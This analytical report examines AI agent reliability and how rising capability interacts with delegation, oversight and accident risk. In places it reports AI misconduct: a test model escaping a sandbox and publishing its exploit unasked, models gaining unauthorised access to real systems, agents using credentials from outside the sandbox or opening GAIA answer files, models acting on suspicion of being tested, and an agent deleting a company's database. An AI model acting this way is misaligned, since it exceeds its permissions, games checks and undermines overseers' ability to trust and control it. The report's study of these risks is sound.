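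This horizon has grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

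A 50% success rate is far too low for most work that people leave unchecked. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The two horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days for 80% and every 207 days for 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

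The gap between 50% and 80% horizons has not closed in newer models. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data for ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, using the 2026 task suite. The fitted slopes imply that nine of the ten had an 80% horizon no longer than a quarter of their 50% horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for such gaps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

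chance of success = (1/2)^(task length / half-life)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. Under the model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% success on a given task about four years after they first reach 50%.

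Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noticed that human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict.

He gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for how the hazard changes:

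chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises with length when k is above 1, and falls with length when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For humans, k was about 0.37. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but k had no clear trend with capability.

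For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means fewer failures on very long tasks but more on short ones, where people expect reliability. The table below shows this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. The middle row uses the kind of curve that METR fits, in which the odds of failure are proportional to a power of the task's length (here, a power of 1).

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
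|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, power of 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |

The three curves agree at 50% by construction, but they differ by a factor of about two at 80% and 17 at 99%. The data don't establish which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for another seven. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, slightly prefers the Weibull but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". So nobody can read a value of p for high-reliability work off METR's chart, even for tasks just like METR's.

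Ord's new title also makes a claim about what happens within a task, and Zhao disputes that the curve supports it. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with an agent half-life of 1,000 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The agent's average success rate is 75% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute tasks. The agent's hazard is constant on each task, yet the curve flattens as if the agent became safer the longer it worked. This happens because the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks at 100 minutes, so hard tasks that are longer still can barely lower the average. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

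Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long. If the hazard falls, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, they are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older data, the evidence favoured a rising hazard for all five leading models. The newer data are less clear. The results pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao excluded tasks whose length METR had estimated instead of measuring it by timing people.

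The method relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that repeated runs are independent and that longer tasks have the same mix of difficulty as shorter ones. Even if the result holds, it has two possible explanations. Agents' errors may compound as they work, or a task's difficulty for an AI system may grow faster than the time a human needs to do it. Only the first would be a reason to break long jobs into short ones and start each afresh. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

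### Work outside the benchmark

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. The last difference matters most for accidents, because an agent can break something, notice, repair it and still pass when mistakes aren't penalized. In a live system, the mistake may already have caused harm by the time the agent notices it, as happened when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

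The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, so a longer 50% horizon has so far meant fewer failures on shorter tasks as well. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, therefore goes too far when he complains that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*). But he is right that nobody has comparable measurements at 95% or 99%. Kwa and colleagues considered their dataset too small to estimate a 95% horizon with confidence.

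METR's latest results suggest that progress is uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an updated evaluation, published in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

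OpenAI's published data on its own use of AI suggest a similar pattern. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these data with forecasts. He reports that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Part of the gap may arise because staff who trust a new system give it harder work of the same length. Even so, the error rate they experienced fell more slowly than the benchmark suggested.

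### Princeton's measures of reliability

METR's horizons treat reliability as a high success rate. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others at Princeton think it involves more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions. *Robustness* is whether it copes when conditions change, such as when a tool fails or a user rewords a request. *Predictability* is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Safety* concerns the consequences of its failures.

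Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds about as often as its stated confidence implies, for example on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it solves than about those it fails. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

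Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers about 24 months of model releases, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The Princeton group has tested 15 agents on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and GAIA poses open-ended questions that take several steps to answer. The table gives some of the scores for the least accurate agent, the most accurate agent and one in between. Every score other than accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

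| Measure | Least accurate agent | Middle | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 50.3% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Compliance with constraints | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

Across all 15 agents, overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that reliability has lagged well behind accuracy. The newest models were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable. On τ-bench, the new models improved slightly.

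Some of this lag comes from how the group measures consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share q of its runs at a task gets a consistency score of (2q − 1)² on that task. An agent that always fails gets 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64. Improving from almost no successes to succeeding about half the time therefore lowers the score, which helps explain why the middle agent in the table has the worst consistency. The measure is useful for judging whether a trial run predicts the next one. But a flat consistency score doesn't mean that p has stopped falling. An agent whose accuracy rises from 17% to 80% fails on about a quarter as many tasks.

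The group also corrected an earlier version of the formula, which gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all. It closed several loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA questions, in one case by opening the file that held them. The published version is therefore better evidence than the preprint, which exaggerated how inconsistent agents were.

The discrimination result is harder to explain away. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing, so its stated confidence was almost useless for identifying its failures, even though it was fairly well calibrated on average. Its users would see fewer errors but get little warning of which results contain them.

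Compliance scores are the closest measure in these data to a rate of harmful errors. They rose from 0.67 for the least accurate agent to 0.99 for the most accurate, which supports the premise that more capable agents make fewer errors. The severity of the remaining violations showed no steady trend. The most accurate agent scored well on severity, but the next two, both about 79% accurate, scored only 0.47 and 0.50, while an agent that was 28% accurate scored 0.73. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

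Anthropic's reports on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, discussed earlier, also show real but incomplete improvement. Comparing error rates fairly between such models requires giving each the same test. If a developer writes new scenarios around the last model's failures, the next model faces a harder test, and its error rate may stay level even though it would do far better on the old one.

### The "hot mess" study

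An error rate also doesn't show whether a system repeats the same mistake or makes a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how this changes with capability. They asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing wrong goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. In the second case, they expect failures to resemble industrial accidents.

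They borrowed a standard distinction from statistics and split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and the right answer is A. If it answers C every time, its error is all bias. If its answers vary among A, B, C and D, much of its error is variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, so it runs from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance).

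For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each answer. Bias was the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer, and variance was the average distance from that average to the individual answers. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Two other ways of splitting error into bias and variance gave similar results.

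They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which let them compare models of the same design at different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that prompt longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with attempts that used less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

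This doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model's reasoning may run longer on attempts where it is already confused. One of the study's experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers made models reason for longer by raising their reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. On easy questions, larger models' remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

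The researchers found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small language models of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They let each model take its own steps from new starting points. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

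The study also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other. This is weak evidence about AI errors because the survey measures people's impressions of very different kinds of entities.

A model can make far fewer errors even when variance accounts for a larger share of them. Suppose one model has a total error of 20 units, with 14 from bias and 6 from variance. A better model has a total error of 4 units, with 1 from bias and 3 from variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is higher in the better model (75% rather than 30%), but its variance is half as large and its total error is four-fifths lower.

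Under some measures, a model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises almost automatically as the model improves. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which software tests a model's code passed, and used squared error. If a model passes a test with probability q, its error is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² comes from bias and q(1 − q) from variance, so its error-incoherence is exactly q. A model that passes the test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that passes it 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 10%. The link is looser across many tests, because a model may always pass some and never pass others. Error-incoherence is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows the size of the error.

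The comparison with industrial accidents is also inexact, because an accident in this report's sense can come from bias. If every copy of an agent wrongly assumes that an access key works only on test data, the resulting deletions are highly consistent but unintended. A system with a bad goal could also act on it only occasionally, which would count as variance. Separating bias from variance shows how repeatable failures are, but intent has to be established in some other way.

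Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why incoherence grows with length. They needed tasks with a well-defined right answer, because bias is undefined without one, and they believe that the training goals behind these tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers specify the goal badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because capability would remove the other errors. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about systems trained towards the wrong goal.

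METR's data suggest that failures on agentic tasks may be more consistent than the phrase "hot mess" implies. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that when METR ran a model several times on one task, every run had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends more on which task the agent has than on luck in a particular run.

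Consistent and inconsistent errors need different remedies. A developer can often find a consistent error by testing, because it appears every time. An inconsistent error may appear only in the eleventh trial, but averaging can reduce it. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging ten answers removes 45% of the total error, and averaging can never remove more than half.

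Averaging several answers works for questions, where extra answers take only computing time. An agent can't average actions such as deleting a database. It could draft ten plans and compare them before acting, but the researchers note that it usually can't undo an action it has already taken.

### How fast the error rate falls

METR's horizons give a rough estimate of how fast failures decline on a fixed task. With a constant hazard, the chance of failing a task much shorter than the horizon is nearly proportional to the task's length divided by the horizon, so doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate. With a Weibull curve and k = 0.6, doubling the horizon divides the failure rate by only about 1.5.

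The table applies both curves to three estimates of how fast the 50% horizon has doubled. The first comes from Kwa and colleagues, the second from MIT Technology Review's account of METR's original plot, and the third from METR's January 2026 figures for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth of horizon in a year | Failure rate divided by, constant hazard | Failure rate divided by, Weibull (k = 0.6) |
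|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| About four months | 8 times | 8 | 3.5 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 17 | 5.5 |

On short, well-defined software tasks, failures have probably fallen by a factor of 2 to 17 a year. The lower half of that range is more plausible for ordinary work, because the Weibull curve fits METR's data better than a constant hazard does and because progress seems slower on real tasks and on matters of judgment. The estimate also assumes that the share of failures that do harm stays the same, but that share could fall as agents learn to stop and ask, or rise as people give them access to more valuable systems.

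These rates apply only while the work stays the same. If people lengthen the tasks as fast as the horizon grows, the failure rate doesn't fall. If the horizon grows eightfold in a year, people give agents tasks four times as long, and the Weibull curve holds, failures per task fall by a factor of only about 1.5, instead of 3.5. Total accident risk would still rise if the product of the number of tasks, the share of errors missed and the loss per error grew by more than half.

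## How better performance leads people to give AI more work and wider access

People tend to give more work to whoever does it well. A firm that finds an AI agent dependable on small repairs has good reason to try it on larger ones, which often need wider permissions. The risk of accidents rises if the extra work and access add more risk than the lower error rate removes.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives heavier use as one reason to expect more capable systems to be riskier. Companies have kept AI out of high-stakes work mostly because the systems weren't good enough to justify heavier use. They have also limited the systems' access and checked their output, especially where mistakes would do great harm. Redwood expects companies to run powerful systems autonomously and on a massive scale, because that will be very productive. If they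 do, the part of today's safety that comes from poor performance will disappear as performance improves. Redwood is writing about AI systems that work against their developers, but this part of its argument applies equally to systems that make mistakes.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic made the same argument about a real model in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which it described as its best-aligned model but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. A careful expert may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to the most remote parts of those climbs. If the expert makes any given climb half as dangerous as the novice would, but leads climbs that are six times as dangerous to begin with, the expert's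 clients face three times the risk that the novice's clients do.

Anthropic describes three ways in which greater capability raises risk:

- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request.
- It often chooses methods that the average user finds unintuitive, so casual checking reveals less.
- It can usually work productively with more autonomy and wider access, which gives users an incentive to watch it less closely.

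A test of an early version shows how a model's skill can increase the damage it does. A simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, which it couldn't have done if it had lacked the skill to escape.

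Not all of this argument concerns accidents. Anthropic uses "misaligned intentions" to cover both misaligned drives and dangerous misunderstandings of what the user wants, and only the misunderstandings are accidents. The points about unfamiliar methods and looser oversight apply fully to accidents, because a reviewer who can't follow a method may also miss an honest mistake in it. In the formula for expected loss, the argument implies a higher loss per missed error (s) and a larger share of errors missed (m). Giving AI harder jobs, and more of them, raises s and the number of tasks (N).

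Anthropic's own staff used its model quite broadly as it proved reliable, much as the argument predicts. They often gave it greater access than earlier models and interacted with it less frequently. They had begun to use an early version widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first that Anthropic had held before wide internal use. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the model's work included research, model training, security and the safeguards on deployed models. The company did not give it permission to manage access controls, and described it as capable but not fully reliable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

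Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in this internal use, nearly all with early versions. It reported that reckless or destructive actions were rarer than with earlier models but tended to have more dramatic consequences. This is what we would expect if p fell while s rose. But Anthropic did not publish the total harm or the number of tasks, so outsiders can't tell which change was larger.

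Anthropic's tests had not revealed the added risk, which came from the model's greater capability and the new uses it allowed. In every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies, all versions of Mythos Preview appeared safer than the previous model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic also struggled to make its automated audits imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. A developer can therefore measure a real improvement in behaviour and still underestimate the risk if it doesn't also track how people use the model.

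Greater capability does not always lead to wider access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly because attackers could have misused its hacking skills. It also urged those partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plan to release a stronger internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But restricting outside access doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, where staff encountered the Mythos Preview incidents.

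Developers can also loosen restrictions on a model. In June Anthropic introduced a new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and made Fable 5 generally available. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that by November Anthropic's safeguards were blocking about 55% fewer requests to Fable 5.2 than to Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the new safeguards were just as robust. If that is right, users gained access without losing protection, but they could still give the model more work, and so more chances to make mistakes.

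### How Anthropic's risk ratings changed

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models' autonomous actions will contribute to catastrophic harm. The ratings exclude "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse, so they don't measure accident risk, but they do depend partly on how people use the models. Anthropic would consider such harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would rate the likelihood higher if models routinely ran major technical projects with very little oversight, much as senior employees do.

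*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Opus 4.6 received almost the same rating, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", but said it was higher than for previous models.

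The risk rating stayed at "very low" for the later models of spring and summer. Anthropic first wrote "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, then corrected it to match the body. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, also posed more risk than earlier Sonnet models.

In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" and made the change to reflect uncertainty. The higher rating is therefore weak evidence that the risk had grown.

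Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's misconfigured test environment connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards in all these tests.

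The three break-ins are hard to classify as accidents or deliberate harm. Anthropic explained that the models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, so a model that believed them could have harmed a real company by mistake. But Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and poor operational security. If the models explained away signs that their targets were real, the harm looks less like an innocent mistake. In either case, the models' actions had consequences outside the test because they were connected to the internet.

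The rating stayed at "low" for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November, even though the models' unsanctioned behaviour in tests fell sharply. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

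One reason for caution about this drop is that the newest models more often suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked this suspicion to a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

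### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives more direct evidence of how people delegate. It uses records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which normally asks permission before certain actions but lets users approve all of them automatically. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

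Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have less need to interrupt because they approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong.

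Letting an agent work without approving each command, and interrupting it when needed, can lower or raise the risk of accidents. A user who knows the agent's weaknesses may catch more errors by watching for trouble than by approving a long series of harmless commands. But interruption works only if the user notices in time and can still undo the damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which was probably too fast for a user to prevent the loss by interrupting, though requiring approval in advance could have prevented it.

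Other figures from the same study show growing autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median turn remained short, at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

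The staff figures fit the premise best, because people intervened less while the agent was getting better. They do not show that more errors went uncaught, since a better agent gives people fewer reasons to intervene. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. So exposure can grow even when capability stays the same.

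The comparison between new and experienced users also does not follow the same people over time. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and users who lost valuable data in the first month may have left.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of their tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) had a human involved in some way, and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. So in early 2026, most delegated actions still had low stakes or some supervision. But 0.8% of a very large number of tool calls can still be many actions. Claude itself also made these classifications, often without being able to see the customer's safeguards.

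Later evidence is less systematic. METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the AI commentator thezvi. A company that gets this much speedup has probably delegated a lot of work to AI. Anthropic also says in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Errors in such work add to net risk because they don't replace errors that humans would have made.

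### Risk compensation

Economists have studied a similar response to safer cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required devices such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. He argued that better-protected drivers had less reason to drive carefully, and that their riskier driving offset nearly all of the benefit.

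His figures over time suggested that deaths among people in cars fell while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose. His comparison between states did not show this shift. If the shift was real, drivers were better protected while people outside the car faced more risk. AI users can pass risk on to others in the same way, as when PocketOS's customers lost their reservations.

Later research has mostly found a smaller offset. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's experiment with Munich taxis, published in 1994, had a result closer to Peltzman's. Drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes took more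 risks than drivers of taxis without them, and had about as many accidents.

Better brakes are a closer parallel to AI capability than seat belts are, because they let a driver go faster and brake later on every trip, while a seat belt helps only in a crash. James Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) suggests that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have something to gain from changing their behaviour and if they are free to change it. Users of AI agents usually meet the first three conditions, since they see the agent succeed, it changes how they work, and delegating more saves them time. Their freedom to delegate more varies, since a bank may forbid uses that a small software company allows.

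Compensation matters more when the offset is larger. The offset is the share of the expected safety gain that is lost because people change their behaviour. Suppose AI accidents cost a firm $100,000 a year and a better system makes a fifth as many harmful errors. If nothing else changed, the expected loss would fall by $80,000. The table shows what happens when the firm also increases its exposure or relaxes its checks, so that N × m × s grows.

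| Growth in N × m × s | Expected loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 0% |
| 3 times | $60,000 | 50% |
| 5 times | $100,000 | 100% |
| 8 times | $160,000 | 175% |

The firm has fewer losses than before, even though its exposure has tripled. A partial offset only slows the fall in risk. Risk rises only if the offset exceeds 100%, which here means that N × m × s must grow more than fivefold. There is fairly strong evidence that people delegate more as AI improves, but it does not establish that total accident risk rises.

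The partial offset usually found in studies of cars may not hold for AI, because drivers have a much narrower range of possible responses. They can go somewhat faster or brake somewhat later, but they can't drive a hundred times as much. A firm can give an agent a hundred times as many tasks within weeks, or let an agent that has only drafted payments start sending them. Nobody has yet measured the offset for AI by tracking error rates, tasks, checks and stakes together.

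### How a run of successes loosens safeguards

In risk compensation, people respond to a real improvement in safety, but they may also relax because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying something valuable in each session. About 47% of its users would complete 750 sessions without such a loss. With a second agent, whose chance is one in 100,000, about 99% would. A clean record of 750 sessions is therefore only about twice as likely with the second agent, although the first is 100 times as likely to cause such a loss in each session.

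In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations can make this mistake. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets of NASA's space shuttle. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. As later flights returned with more damage, they came to treat it as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed after launch and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

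Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She thought managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before it, and the standard moved a little at a time.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and together these pressures push an organisation towards the limit of safe operation. When a system has several layers of protection, people may not see how close the limit is, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work.

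PocketOS's set-up shows how this can happen with AI agents. It had an overly broad access key, no confirmation step and backups stored with the live data. Each weakness could have gone unnoticed for years if the other protections had been in place, but one mistaken action by the agent exposed all three.

A similar problem may affect how developers judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its misalignment assessment on eight claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed. It acknowledged that the model's greater capability weakened several of the supporting arguments, but said that its conclusions had more support than they needed. thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but worried that this method could let Anthropic keep relying on an argument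 that was no longer credible, by dismissing each small change in turn.

With more capable agents, access may widen further before anyone notices. If errors become ten times rarer, a firm will on average complete ten times as many tasks between errors, and it can keep widening the agent's access during that time. An early, minor loss might have persuaded the firm to restrict the agent, but if the first loss comes later, the agent may already have access to much more valuable systems.

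## How supervision weakens when errors become rare

The invented insurance example assumed that m, the share of harmful errors that supervision misses, rose from 5% for letters to 40% for claims. Studies of what people do when the AI is wrong can test this assumption, but figures on how often users approve or interrupt an agent can't confirm it.

Supervision could weaken in four ways as AI improves. When errors are rare, people may stop paying attention or lose the skill they need to recognise them. The AI may also produce more work than people can read, or use methods they can't follow, both of which would strain reviewers even if errors were as common as before.

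### Lapses of attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also get worse at the work once the machine does it for them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

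Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured lapses of this kind in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people the monitor's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants caught about 82% of the missed malfunctions when reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was steady.

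This experiment compared steady with varying reliability, so it doesn't show that people miss more errors when errors are rarer. Participants were very good at spotting malfunctions when that was their only task, whether or not reliability varied.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity directly in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The miss rate rose more slowly than the tools became rarer, so the number of missed tools per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 16 to 3.

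Attention also depends on how much of a job the machine does. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that with more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but performed worse when it failed. This drop in performance was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. AI agents are well beyond that point, because they both choose actions and carry them out.

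### Recruiters with better and worse AI

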